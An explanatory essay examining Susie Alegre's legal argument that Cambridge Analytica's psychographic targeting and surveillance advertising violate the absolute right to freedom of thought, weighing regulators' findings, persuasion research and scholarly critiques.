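# Susie Alegre on surveillance advertising, political microtargeting and Cambridge Analytica

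## What did Cambridge Analytica do, and did it work?

In surveillance advertising, companies track what people do online, build profiles of their behaviour and use those profiles to choose which adverts each person sees. The industry usually calls this behavioural advertising. Susie Alegre, an international human rights lawyer, argues that profiling people in order to influence them individually violates the right to freedom of thought. She first made this argument about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used Facebook data to profile American voters, then extended it to online advertising as a whole and later to artificial intelligence.

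Alegre came to the law in her late twenties, after a degree in French and philosophy. In an interview with Emma Park, editor of the *Freethinker*, she described working on criminal and extradition cases, and later on policy for Amnesty International, the UN and the EU. She also sits as a deputy High Court judge. By her own account, she had worked on data protection for some time without seeing why it mattered so much. Then, in January 2017, she read about Cambridge Analytica. In *Inside Your Head*, Alegre (2021) recalls that the idea of someone using her data to "press my psychological buttons" for political ends seemed to her to threaten something other than privacy. She looked for cases and scholarship on freedom of thought in the digital age, found almost nothing, and wrote *Rethinking Freedom of Thought for the 21st Century*, published in the *European Human Rights Law Review* in 2017.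 She later wrote two books, *Freedom to Think* (2022) and *Human Rights, Robot Wrongs* (2024). The article predates the scandal of March 2018 by most of a year, so Alegre formed her view from press reports and the firm's own publicity, before any regulator had published findings.

Contextual advertising, the older alternative to surveillance advertising, chooses ads to suit the page rather than the reader, as when a tent maker advertises on a camping website. Political microtargeting means sending different political messages to small groups or individuals based on data about them. Psychographic profiling infers personality traits from data such as Facebook "Likes", so that a campaign can send an anxious voter one message and an adventurous voter another.

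Most human rights, including privacy and freedom of expression, are qualified, which means a state may limit them for a legitimate and proportionate reason. No interference with an absolute right, such as the right not to be tortured, can be justified. Freedom of thought is absolute as far as it concerns what lawyers call the forum internum, a person's inner thoughts and opinions as opposed to their expression. Alegre relies here on the UN Human Rights Committee, which wrote in 1993 that the right "does not permit any limitations whatsoever". In a privacy dispute, a company can admit the intrusion and defend it as proportionate. That defence isn't available for an absolute right, so the legal question is whether Cambridge Analytica interfered with freedom of thought at all, which depends on what it actually did.

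### From a personality quiz to the voter file

Two regulators investigated Cambridge Analytica, and their accounts agree on the essentials. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ruled against the firm in 2019. *Opinion of the Commission*, by Commissioner Noah Joshua Phillips, sets out the facts. Cambridge Analytica, by then bankrupt, did not contest the case, so nobody challenged those facts in the proceedings. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had more evidence. Its closing letter to Parliament (ICO, 2020) drew on 700 terabytes of data, 31 servers, internal emails and interviews with former staff.

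Cambridge Analytica belonged to SCL, a British group of companies, and Alexander Nix ran both the firm and its sister company SCL Elections. In late 2013 or early 2014, the two companies learned that psychologists at the University of Cambridge could predict personality from Facebook Likes. They scored people on the "OCEAN" scale, which measures openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. SCL approached several academics and reached an agreement with one, Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at the university.

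Part of Kogan's appeal was that he already had a Facebook app. At the time, Facebook let outside apps collect data about their users and about all of those users' Facebook friends, even friends who had never used the app. In April 2014 Facebook announced that it would end this access, but it gave existing apps another year. Facebook refused Kogan's request for access beyond that year, and the ICO established that his app kept collecting data through the grace period. On 4 June 2014 his new company, Global Science Research, signed a contract with SCL to harvest profiles in eleven US states, score those people's personalities and match the results to voter records. A second agreement in January 2015 added the other thirty-nine states.

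A survey company recruited Americans in four waves over the summer of 2014 and paid them a few dollars to answer questions about themselves. They were then asked for access to their Facebook data. Half of them at first refused, according to Phillips, so the firm and Kogan added a false reassurance: "we will NOT download your name or any other identifiable information". The app took each user's Facebook ID, which leads to a named profile, along with their gender, birthdate, city, Likes and list of friends. It also took the friends' names.

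Kogan used the paid participants' questionnaire answers and Likes to train a model to predict personality traits from Likes. He then used it to score their friends, for whom he had Likes but no questionnaire answers. He generally wanted at least ten Likes before he trusted a score. The profiles were then matched by name, date of birth and location to the voter files and consumer data that SCL already held. A finished record combined a voter's predicted personality with their name, address, age, voting frequency and likely party.

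Estimates of the number of victims vary. The first reports in 2018 gave 50 million Facebook users, and by July the ICO was giving 87 million, Facebook's own upper estimate for the whole world. Phillips gave 250,000 to 270,000 app users in the United States and 50 to 65 million of their friends, at least 30 million of them identifiable American consumers. The most useful number for understanding the politics of the affair is the roughly 30 million registered US voters whose data Kogan eventually passed to SCL.

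How campaigns used all this is the least clear part. SCL grouped similar voters into clusters that it could target with political adverts, and it placed adverts on Facebook through contractors, including the Canadian company AggregateIQ. The ICO suspected that some of the data was used in the 2016 presidential campaign, but its investigators could not determine from the digital evidence whether any particular campaign had used Kogan's data, or which parts of it.

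Reporters had written about the Facebook data as early as December 2015, and Facebook then demanded its deletion. Kogan and SCL certified that they had complied, but copies or models derived from the data survived. The ICO's *Investigation into data analytics for political purposes update* dates the start of the formal British inquiry to May 2017, when Alegre was finishing her article. The wider public took notice only in March 2018, when the *Guardian* published an interview with Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee. The company filed for bankruptcy that May.

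Facebook paid a £500,000 penalty in Britain. In the United States, it accepted a $5 billion civil penalty for deceiving users about their control over their privacy. A British court fined SCL Elections £18,000 for ignoring an enforcement notice. Nix accepted an FTC settlement that required him to destroy the data and the algorithms derived from it, and he may not serve as a company director in Britain for seven years. These penalties were for careless handling of data, misleading people about it or defying the regulator, not for the attempt to influence voters, which was the part that had alarmed Alegre.

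### The publicity and the findings

The press reports available to Alegre in early 2017 conflicted. Her footnotes cite a *Motherboard* article from 28 January, "The Data That Turned the World Upside Down", and a March *New York Times* piece with a headline about the many people who scoffed at the firm's claims. She therefore wrote cautiously that the Trump campaign had "reportedly" used the technique, that "some reports" also connected it with Leave.EU in the Brexit referendum, and that others had questioned its effectiveness. She considered that doubt irrelevant because, in her view, the attempt is wrong even if it fails.

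The regulator's findings mostly support the sceptics. SCL's marketing material claimed more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, which the ICO thought was probably an exaggeration. According to an inventory from September 2015, the firm held about 50 data points from voter files and about 500 from consumer databases on 160 million people, all bought from ordinary commercial suppliers. Its psychographic data covered 30 million people, with ten data points each. Yet the 2018 *Guardian* story, as summarised in *Is the Use of Personality Based Psychometrics by Cambridge Analytical Psychological Science's "Nuclear Bomb" Moment?*, said the firm had created psychological profiles of 230 million Americans.

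The firm's analysts used free, common software libraries rather than secret technology, and tested different models to see which predicted best, as most data scientists do. The ICO warned that the models had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. That included nearly all of the 30 million voters, because they were friends of quiz-takers and had answered no questions themselves. The firm's own staff doubted that the work was reliable, and worried that it didn't match what their bosses were telling the public.

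The findings on Brexit are narrower than either side has sometimes claimed. The ICO concluded that no one could have used Kogan's data in the referendum, because it concerned American voters. Cambridge Analytica did a limited amount of work for Leave.EU, analysing membership data of the UK Independence Party. Some evidence also pointed to a 2014 plan to target British voters in the same way, but it came to nothing. Byline Times, in *Outside the system* (2020), complained that pro-Brexit figures were presenting a letter of limited scope as a general acquittal, and that informed investigators had never alleged the link it ruled out. The first complaint is fair, but the second is harder to accept, because Alegre could cite reports of such a link in 2017. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, a later research paper, still describes Cambridge Analytica in its introduction as involved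 in the Vote Leave campaign. In fact, AggregateIQ produced Vote Leave's Facebook adverts, using the campaign's own data and Facebook's standard tools.

Watkin (2018), in *Cambridge Analytica used our secrets for profit*, quotes Kogan's statement to a US Senate committee that the data was "entirely ineffective" for personalised Facebook adverts. His statement warrants some caution, because he had good reason to play the matter down, just as Nix had good reason to talk it up. The larger problem is that neither regulator measured whether the firm's adverts changed any votes, and the records they recovered would hardly have allowed it. Any judgement about whether the method could work has to come from other research, which has examined separately how well a computer can infer someone's personality and whether knowing it helps to persuade them.

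### The two studies behind Alegre's article

Alegre cites a study of how well personality can be predicted from Facebook Likes, *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015). The researchers trained a model to predict the scores of 86,220 volunteers who had filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire on Facebook. They also asked the volunteers' Facebook friends to judge them. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the volunteers' own answers, compared with 0.49 for the friends' judgements (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none). The model did better when it had more Likes to use. The University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection* reports that it needed ten to beat a work colleague, 70 to beat a friend or housemate, 150 to beat a parent or sibling and 300 to beat a spouse. The average user had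 about 227 at the time.

This result is striking but easy to overstate. The human judges used a ten-item questionnaire, much cruder than the one the volunteers had completed. Accuracy was measured against what people reported about themselves, so a friend who knew someone better than they knew themselves would have been marked wrong. The model's correlation of 0.56 also leaves most of the variation unexplained. *Toward Psychoinformatics*, discussing an earlier study of Likes, squares the correlation to get the share of variation that two measures have in common, so 0.40 gives 16%. By the same calculation, the 2015 model captured about 31% of the variation in personality, and friends' judgments captured about 24%. That may be enough to sort millions of people into rough groups, but it leaves a lot of room for error about any one of them. Kogan would also accept a score based on ten Likes,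 and with that few the Cambridge model was only slightly more accurate than a work colleague.

The other study Alegre cites concerns influence. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) altered what 689,003 Facebook users saw for one week in January 2012. Facebook's software hid some of the friends' posts that contained positive words from one group of users, and some that contained negative words from another. For control groups, it hid a similar share of posts at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts.

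When users saw fewer positive posts, positive words in their own updates fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and negative words rose by 0.04 points. When they saw fewer negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. The standardised effect sizes ranged from 0.001 to 0.02, and psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small. Kramer and colleagues conceded that the effects were small but argued that they mattered at Facebook's scale, where even the smallest would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. That is a reasonable point about populations, but it lends little support to the idea that Facebook could control a particular person's mood. The experiment also measured words, which are at best a rough guide to feelings.

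Commentators have often described the result more dramatically. Scientific American's blog post *Cambridge Analytica and Online Manipulation* said Facebook could make people happier or sadder "on a massive scale". Alegre likewise wrote that the research showed Facebook "could alter the emotional state of users". Her complaint about consent is better supported. The researchers had treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent, and the journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that the data collection may not have been fully consistent with that principle.

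According to Alegre, behavioural microtargeting, the term Cambridge Analytica used on its website, combined the ideas behind these two studies. This seems right as a description of the firm's ambition, but the studies don't show that the combination works. Youyou and colleagues never tried to persuade anyone, and Kramer and colleagues assigned people at random without looking at their personalities.

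### Experiments on targeted messages

The first large test of the combination appeared a few months after Alegre's article, and two of its four authors had also worked on the 2015 study of Likes. In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) ran three advertising campaigns on Facebook that reached about 3.7 million people. They advertised consumer products because they considered these ethically uncontroversial. Facebook did not let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers used Likes associated with personality instead. People who liked "Stargate", for example, were more introverted on average, while those who liked "Making People Laugh" were more extraverted. Professional designers and copywriters made adverts to suit each type.

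In the first campaign, for a British beauty retailer, introverted and extraverted women saw adverts that either matched or clashed with their presumed personality. Those who saw a matching advert were 1.54 times as likely to buy. However, the campaign reached more than 3.1 million women and led to only 390 purchases, about 15 per 100,000 women with matching adverts and 10 per 100,000 with the others. Matching made no difference to clicks. A second campaign, for a crossword app, matched adverts to people's openness to experience, and matching raised installations by a factor of 1.31. Nearly all of the increase came from people low in openness. Those high in openness installed the app slightly more often after seeing the mismatched advert, but the difference could have been due to chance. In the third campaign, an advert rewritten for introverts ("Phew! Hard day?") brought in about 1.2 times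 as many installations of a puzzle game as the company's usual advert.

Matz and colleagues called their estimate conservative because they had targeted each person using a single Like. But they did not assign people to adverts at random, as a proper experiment would. Facebook's delivery system decided who saw which advert, and it is designed to show each one to the people most likely to respond. If the matching advert happened to reach keener shoppers, it would have sold more whatever its wording. Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson made this objection in a letter to the same journal in 2018. The paper's own figures show that delivery could be uneven. Among people low in openness, the matching crossword advert reached 18,210 and the clashing one 8,926. Unequal group sizes do not prove that the groups contained different kinds of people, and the researchers did control for age and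 gender. Still, the 1.54 is safer as a sign that matching can help than as a measure of how much it helps.

Persuading someone to buy face cream is also different from changing their vote. Researchers have continued to study political messages, and they describe the results in slightly different ways. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, regard the benefits of microtargeting as well established. In three studies they compared political adverts tailored to personality with untailored ones, and showed some participants a pop-up warning. The tailored adverts kept their advantage despite the warning, which suggests that disclosure labels may not solve the problem. The introduction to *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, a study of AI-written arguments, is more guarded. It says that most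 scholars accept that microtargeting persuades, but that others dispute its underlying assumption that different kinds of people respond differently to the same message. If everyone responds in much the same way, a campaign does best to show everybody its strongest advert.

Ben Tappin and colleagues tested that assumption in 2023, in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*. They pretested adverts on American policy issues, used machine learning to work out which advert suited which kind of person, and compared this strategy with simpler ones in survey experiments. When all the adverts aimed to influence the same policy attitude, targeting beat the alternatives by 70% or more on average. But the advantage appeared mainly on one of the two issues, and it shrank when the researchers used targeting to choose which issue to raise with each person.

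They also found no sign that targeting on more than one characteristic brought any further gain. If a single fact about a voter provides most of the benefit of targeting, Cambridge Analytica's personality scores may have added little for a campaign that already knew someone's likely party. A campaign could estimate likely party from commercially available voter files, without harvesting anybody's Likes.

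## Why does Alegre say such targeting violates freedom of thought?

Alegre's legal argument turns on what Cambridge Analytica was trying to do, and on how human rights law treats attempts to get inside people's heads. Alegre doesn't number her steps in the 2017 article, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Two treaties protect freedom of thought: the European Convention on Human Rights in Article 9, and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in Article 18. The next article of each, 10 and 19 respectively, protects freedom of opinion.
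2. Both freedoms are absolute where a person's inner life is concerned. In General Comment 22, its 1993 interpretation of Article 18, the UN Human Rights Committee added that even a public emergency makes no difference to freedom of thought.
3. The right has three elements, which Alegre takes from the legal scholar Ben Vermeulen: not to have to reveal one's thoughts, not to have them manipulated, and not to suffer a penalty for them.
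4. Profiling extracts people's thoughts from their data, and targeting uses the results to manipulate them.
5. The intention to do this is enough, even if the technique fails.
6. Nobody can justify an interference with an absolute right, however good the purpose.
7. States must therefore avoid such practices themselves and also stop companies from engaging in them.

In *The right to freedom of thought*, O'Callaghan, Cronin and colleagues (2023) write that the dominant view among scholars is that the right is absolute. They point out that both treaties let states limit only the freedom to "manifest" a religion or belief, which implies that states may not limit unexpressed thoughts.

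What counts as thought is less settled. Alegre reads the word broadly, to include her choice of socks, her feelings about Monday mornings and her views on capital punishment. She relies partly on a European decision, *Salonen v Finland*, in which parents' wish to give their child a particular name came within the scope of the right. But the European Court of Human Rights has required beliefs to reach "a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance". Alegre thinks this test applies to beliefs and not to thoughts, but the Dutch legal scholar Sjors Ligthart also applies it to the absolute right to freedom of thought. If he is right, a political opinion would probably qualify and a passing wish for face cream would not, so her argument would be stronger against Cambridge Analytica than against advertising in general.

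Alegre objects that profiling infers more about people than they disclose. Someone may be happy for friends to see that they liked a post about Salvador Dalí and another about kittens, but not want anyone to infer their deeper psychological traits from those likes. Platforms also record what people look at without liking, and for how long. General Comment 22 partly supports her because it forbids compelling anyone to reveal their thoughts, although "compelling" may be too strong a word for what happened to Facebook users. Alegre answers that people often have little choice, since they must hand over data to get basic services.

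Her example of a penalty is a 2016 plan by the car insurer Admiral to set young drivers' premiums using an analysis of their Facebook posts. Admiral would have treated short sentences, lists and exact meeting times as signs of a conscientious driver, and exclamation marks and frequent use of "always" and "never" as signs of an overconfident one. Facebook refused to allow it, citing its privacy policy. Some drivers could have received a discount, but Alegre notes that others would have paid more because of what their posts implied about their personalities.

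Cambridge Analytica's targeting falls mainly under the right not to have one's thoughts manipulated, and this element seems to have the weakest legal basis. The passages Alegre quotes from General Comment 22 do not mention manipulation. In *Enslaving Minds*, Ligthart (2025) observes that commentators on the treaties usually write about impermissible "influence" or "interference", for instance by coercion. He complains that Alegre cites such commentators but then switches to "manipulation" without explaining why. Article 19 of the Covenant, which protects the right to hold opinions "without interference", might be a better basis for her claim, though it leaves open what counts as interference.

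Human rights treaties bind states rather than companies, so the last step of Alegre's argument connects private firms' conduct to the duties of states. States must respect rights, protect people from abuses by others, and take active measures so that people can enjoy their rights in practice. In Alegre's view, a government is not excused from these duties just because most of the interference comes from the private sector.

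### Why the attempt is enough

Alegre claims that the intention to interfere with thought is enough for a violation, so she does not have to prove an effect that no regulator measured. In 2017 she wrote cautiously that trying to read people's thoughts and change them unnoticed "must surely amount to an attempt to interfere" with freedom of thought, and that lawyers needed to examine whether the premise itself was unlawful. She was firmer in *An interview with Susie Alegre* (Walter, 2022), saying that the whole idea of surveillance advertising was a violation "whether or not it works in practice".

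In the same interview, Alegre gave the example of a Remain supporter in the Brexit referendum. Without changing this voter's mind, the other side can use what it knows about her to make her a little less likely to vote, and give a Leave supporter an extra push to vote. Alegre wondered whether something similar had happened to her, though she said she would never know. Everybody in her Facebook feed had agreed with her, and perhaps that had made her complacent.

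The ICO concluded that Kogan's data was not used in the referendum, so the example is hypothetical for his profiles. It still shows why Alegre will not wait for proof. The woman on the sofa holds the same opinion as before, cannot tell an induced mood from an ordinary one, and has no reason to complain, so her case would never reach a court that required evidence of a changed mind. But if her opinion about Europe is unchanged, the campaign has interfered only with her mood or motivation. Whether the absolute right covers those depends on Alegre's broad reading of "thought".

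Alegre supports the claim with the precautionary principle, which is used in environmental law. Under the UNESCO definition she quotes, people should act to avoid or reduce "morally unacceptable harm" that is scientifically plausible but uncertain. This includes harm imposed without adequate consideration of the victims' human rights, and Alegre thinks the principle clearly applies to technology that can interfere with thought.

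The precautionary principle is a reasonable ground for regulating before the evidence is complete, but it fits badly with an absolute right. UNESCO's definition also calls for action proportional to the seriousness of the potential harm, consideration of the action's drawbacks, and continuing scientific analysis of whether the harm is plausible. Anyone who relies on precaution must therefore consider experiments like Tappin's and whether a milder measure would be enough, neither of which matters if the attempt is itself a violation. Alegre uses the two arguments together, but precaution alone does not support the conclusion that no justification is possible.

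Subliminal advertising may be a better parallel. As Alegre told Park, it is illegal in Europe even though nobody has proved that it works. Lawmakers can evidently ban a technique because of its aim. That doesn't mean the technique violates an absolute right, since lawmakers ban many things that violate no human right.

### Wrong guesses and consent

Alegre argues that profiling remains a threat even if personality scores are as unreliable as the ICO suspected, and a firm that guesses wrongly has not learned anybody's thoughts. She compares profiling to the witch trials. A witchfinder who infers from a wart and a black cat that a woman is a witch will probably have her burned, whether or not she ever had "a witchy thought". Alegre's modern examples include financial companies that use data to decide who is a risky kind of person. She says the drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human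 Rights understood that inferences about a person's mind could matter as much as knowledge of it.

The comparison is convincing for penalties, where a false inference can hurt someone at least as much as a true one, but less so for persuasion. If a campaign mistakes an introvert for an extravert, it sends her an advert written for extraverts. If matching adverts to personality has any effect, that advert should influence her less than one written for introverts. Wrong inferences therefore strengthen Alegre's case against Admiral's scheme more than her case against Cambridge Analytica.

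Alegre does not think that consent makes such targeting acceptable. In 2017 she doubted that accepting long, unreadable terms counted as informed agreement, but she still wanted people to be able to opt in or out of algorithms that interpret their activity. In her book *Freedom to Think*, she takes the stricter view that people cannot sell their absolute rights, just as they cannot lawfully sell themselves into slavery or agree to torture.

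*Freedom of Thought* (2024), which Alegre wrote with Aaron Shull for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, offers a way to reconcile these positions. Free and informed consent may mean that no interference has taken place. A patient who tells a therapist about her fears, for example, has chosen to disclose her thoughts. But consent cannot justify a practice that clearly interferes with freedom of thought, and agreement given under pressure is not really consent. Few of these distinctions matter for Cambridge Analytica, because most of the people it profiled were friends of Kogan's quiz-takers and had not been asked for consent.

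### Persuasion, nudges and the trouble with absolute rights

Alegre distinguishes such targeting from other persuasion by its use of insight into an individual. A right against having one's mind changed at all would forbid much of public life, because every advert, campaign speech and newspaper column tries to change somebody's mind. Park raised a version of this objection by asking whether people ever receive information that nobody has manipulated, and Alegre agreed that it is all designed to affect behaviour. But a billboard addresses a broad group, while an online advert can draw on live data about one person's emotional state. She contrasted advertising a tent on a camping website with offering online gambling to someone who is scrolling through a miserable Facebook feed at three in the morning and is clearly feeling low.

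That answers the crude form of the objection, and she and Shull say in the CIGI report that not every influence violates the right. But hard cases remain, such as the good salesman or doorstep canvasser who reads a stranger's mood and adjusts his pitch to it without saying so. Alegre could point to the scale of online profiling and the amount of data behind it, but these are differences of degree, and an absolute right needs a threshold for what counts as a violation.

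O'Callaghan and colleagues also worry that enforcing the right to be free from impermissible influence could chill expression, which free thought also needs. That right is absolute and the right to speak is qualified, so the first should prevail whenever they conflict. Alegre regards most arguments about free expression as red herrings, because her complaint concerns how platforms distribute speech. She told Park that it doesn't matter if a man in the pub thinks the earth is flat, but it does matter if a platform identifies people who are susceptible to conspiracy theories and serves them more. This is a good reply for recommendation algorithms but a weaker one for political campaigns, which have always involved deciding what to say to whom.

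Ligthart doubts that an absolute right is the proper protection against most influences on the mind. Philosophers generally think manipulation is wrong but sometimes justified, and it makes little sense to give absolute protection against something that is sometimes justified. His examples of possibly legitimate influence include governments nudging people towards vaccination and doctors giving antipsychotic drugs to an unwilling patient to prevent imminent harm. He prefers to use qualified rights, such as the rights to private life and mental integrity, for most influences, and the absolute right for only the most severe. In *Reconsidering the absolute nature of the right to freedom of thought* (2025), he goes further, denying that existing law makes the right completely absolute and suggesting a few implied limitations that would leave its essence intact.

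To identify the severe cases, Ligthart explores the concept of exploitation from the law on slavery and human trafficking. One version, borrowed from the legal scholar Marija Jovanovic, has three conditions: the exploiter abuses a vulnerability, gains excessively from it and keeps doing so over time. A gambling company that targeted the same unhappy person every night might meet these conditions, but a campaign that sent a voter a few tailored adverts probably would not.

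In 2017, Alegre had criticised a similar proposal by the scholars Bublitz and Merkel for a new and limited right to mental self-determination. She thought it would dilute the existing right and gradually lead to accepting some interference with the mind. But Ligthart's qualified rights are not new, so her objection only partly applies to him. From her point of view, the main problem with his approach is that companies could again argue that their interference is proportionate.

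Government nudging is a hard case for Alegre's position. The UK's Behavioural Insights Team, or "Nudge Unit", uses behavioural science to steer people's decisions about matters such as health care and personal finance. Alegre accepts that her argument applies to the unit, because she holds that technology designed to manipulate thought is impermissible whatever its goal. Yet she asks only that the unit give "careful attention" to freedom of thought when it designs its interventions, which sounds more like the treatment of a qualified right than an absolute one. Her later emphasis on individual profiles suggests a way to resolve this, since a reworded letter sent to every taxpayer uses nobody's psychological profile, but the 2017 article does not make that distinction.

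O'Callaghan and colleagues have a more basic doubt. They find no legal authority on precisely what the right to freedom of thought means, and no consensus on what it protects. Even the boundary of the mind is disputed. Some philosophers count a diary or a smartphone as part of a person's thinking, and some psychologists hold that speaking aloud can form a thought as well as express it. Alegre agrees that the right is undefined, which she blames on the old assumption that nobody could reach inner thoughts. She sees this as a reason to define the right now.

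The same researchers ask whether the alarm about neurotechnology, big data and AI resembles a moral panic, in which society reacts completely out of proportion to the harm or the risk. One of their examples is the fear in the 1950s that gory comic books produced juvenile delinquents. They raise the question mainly because of exaggerated claims about brain scans, and they do not answer it. They don't dismiss the subject, and suggest that legal action over the misuse of personal data could help to clarify the right. Still, their question fits Cambridge Analytica fairly well, because its publicity went far beyond what the regulators found. Alegre usually answers that the attempt is wrong whether or not it works. That doesn't meet the criticism, because it leaves out how much harm there is or might be, which determines whether a reaction is disproportionate.

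### Where to draw the line

Alegre claims less than her boldest sentences suggest. She told Walter that many of the practices in *Freedom to Think* show where things are heading, and would not necessarily violate the right "in the strict kind of legal sense". Later in the same conversation she did call surveillance advertising a violation, but added "if I'm right in that". When Park asked her in 2024 where influence becomes manipulation, she replied that the answer is "always fact-specific". That would be a sensible answer from a judge, but it is awkward for her case that the law should forbid a whole kind of advertising without examining each advert.

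In October 2021, Ahmed Shaheed, the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief from 2016 to 2022, presented the UN's first substantive study of freedom of thought since the Universal Declaration of 1948. He proposed four criteria for judging individual cases but did not claim that the list was complete. Alegre and Shull commented on each of them.

| Criterion | Shaheed's question | Alegre and Shull's comment |
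|---|---|---|
| Consent | Did the person agree, freely and with enough information? | Consent may show that there was no interference, but cannot excuse a clear one |
| Concealment | Would a reasonable person be aware of the intended influence? | Concealment is evidence of intent and does not settle the matter |
| Unequal power | Does the influencer have more power, and use it to promote one narrative over others? | Large platforms almost always have more power, chiefly because they have more information |
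| Harm | Is there harm in intent or effect? Commentators disagree about whether there has to be | Manipulation is a harm in itself |

The case against Cambridge Analytica is strong on consent and unequal power, and a little less straightforward on concealment. Voters could recognise a Facebook advert as an attempt to influence them, but could not know whether a personality score had determined which advert they saw. Harm is the weakest part of the case if it means an effect on votes. Alegre and Shull avoid that problem by treating manipulation as harmful by definition, because it violates an absolute right. But harm then cannot help anyone tell manipulation from lawful influence, because they would already have to know that the influence was manipulation to call it harmful.

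Alegre and Shull would add eight factors of their own, including the scale of a practice, how long and how intensely people are exposed to it, whether it is designed to bypass reason, whether it targets weaknesses revealed by data, and whether people can refuse it in practice. Success in changing anyone's mind is not one of the eight, which is consistent with Alegre's view that the attempt is enough to violate freedom of thought. They do not explain how a court should weigh the factors against each other.

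They want the Human Rights Committee to do that in a new General Comment, because the 1993 text predates social media and courts have rarely considered the right. One exception is a 2019 Spanish ruling on political profiling. Shaheed had also encouraged a new comment, as did an advisory committee of the UN Human Rights Council in a draft report on neurotechnology. In 2023, O'Callaghan and colleagues wondered whether there was any interest in one.

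There has been little sign of it since. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, a separate body, discussed children's freedom of thought in its 2021 comment on the digital environment. But the Human Rights Committee chose freedom of association for its latest General Comment, and had completed a first reading of the draft by March, according to UN Geneva (2026). *UN Issues Progressive New Guidance on Freedom of Association* (Marquez, 2026) reported in November that the Committee had adopted the text as General Comment No. 38. The Committee's guidance on freedom of thought is still the comment it wrote in 1993.

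## What would a ban on surveillance advertising forbid, and how far has the law gone?

In 2017 Alegre did not ask for a ban on any kind of advertising. She wanted people to be able to opt in or out of algorithms that interpret their activity, but most of her proposals were for institutions. She wanted new guidance on freedom of thought, a UN expert or working group on threats to the autonomy of the mind, and test cases in the courts. She also suggested a dedicated body to oversee technology that might interfere with minds. A code of media ethics would start from a principle she took from the law professor Eben Moglen, "do not surveille the reader".

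In *Protecting Freedom of Thought in the Digital Age*, Alegre (2021) emphasised states' duty to regulate businesses. A year later she told Walter that advertising that analyses what is going on inside someone's head to manipulate them individually "should never be allowed".

The later position fits an absolute right better than the earlier one did. Data protection law mostly regulates how companies handle data. Suppose a company has a record of what a woman scrolls through at night. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a regulator would ask whether the company had her consent or another legal basis, told her what it was doing, kept the record secure and deleted it in time. If so, the company may go ahead. Alegre asks why the company wants the record. If the purpose is to work out how the woman feels and exploit it, Alegre's position is that good handling makes no difference,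 because there are "some things that your data can never be used for".

### The tent, the gambling advert and the cases between

Alegre's examples of a tent advert and a gambling advert are easy to tell apart. The tent seller needs to know only that someone has opened a camping page, whereas the gambling company needs a record of what a person is doing at three in the morning and a guess about her mood, which it then chooses to take advantage of.

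Targeting by age or town seems to fall outside Alegre's wording. A railcard advert shown to everyone under 25, or a plumber's advert shown to everyone in Leeds, uses personal data but doesn't analyse anybody's mind. That changes if age or place is used to infer something more revealing. Attendance at a political rally, for example, reveals much more about someone's opinions than a postcode does. Jeremy Ng's 2025 article in the *Georgetown Journal of International Law*, *Algorithmic Advertising as a Wicked Problem*, cites a warning from Brookings Institution researchers that campaigns could use location data to find people who had attended such rallies.

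It is less clear whether a ban would cover adverts based on past purchases. If a man buys a tent and then sees adverts for sleeping bags, the shop has guessed what he needs rather than how he feels. But Alegre also complained to Walter that companies use people's weekly shopping to analyse what kind of person they are, and a few months of receipts might suggest a pregnancy, a drinking problem or a divorce. She does not say how much a company must infer from a sales record before it is analysing someone's mind.

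Her broad definition of thought adds to the difficulty. If a choice of socks counts as a thought, so does wanting a sleeping bag, and a ban would cover nearly every advert chosen from a person's history. That rule would be simple, but a ban limited to inferred moods, personality traits and weaknesses would be closer to what an absolute right might plausibly protect. To enforce the narrower ban, a regulator would have to find out what each company's software was inferring, and sometimes there may be no explicit inference to find. For example, advertisers can ask a platform for a "lookalike audience" of people who resemble their existing customers, and a drug company can reach people with a particular illness this way without anyone recording who is ill.

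Under either version, a gambling company could still advertise between two and four in the morning beside articles about debt. It would have no profile of any reader but might reach the same unhappy woman. Chatham House's *Mental Autonomy Must be Preserved as Tech Advances* (2020) makes the general point that political thinking can be manipulated without personally targeted messages. A ban on surveillance advertising would therefore remove one means of interfering with thought and leave others in place.

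Europe's ban on subliminal advertising gives Alegre a precedent for outlawing a technique, but the ban she proposes would be harder to enforce. An inspector can find a hidden image by slowing the film down, but a surveillance advert for a tent may look exactly like a contextual one. The inspector would need the company's records to find out why a particular person saw it.

### The campaigns of 2021

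Others called for a ban before Alegre did so in these terms, mostly for different reasons. In March 2021 a coalition of 38 American groups published an open letter under the slogan "Ban Surveillance Advertising". According to WIRED's *This Group Wants to ‘Ban Surveillance Advertising’* (2021), the idea came from a campaigner named Lehrich after the assault on the US Capitol that January. The signatories blamed the business model for rewarding polarising and extreme content, and for helping Google and Facebook dominate the advertising market at the expense of the news media.

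The Norwegian Consumer Council's *Time to Ban Surveillance-Based Advertising* (2021) followed in June. It describes ten kinds of harm, including manipulation, privacy violations, discrimination, fraud, security risks and damage to competition. The Council accepted that a ban would not end manipulation, since all marketing can be manipulative. Its definition of surveillance-based advertising is wider than Alegre's wording, because it includes advertising aimed at groups as well as individuals and does not require analysis of a person's inner state. The railcard advert would probably count if a platform used personal data to pick out the under-25s.

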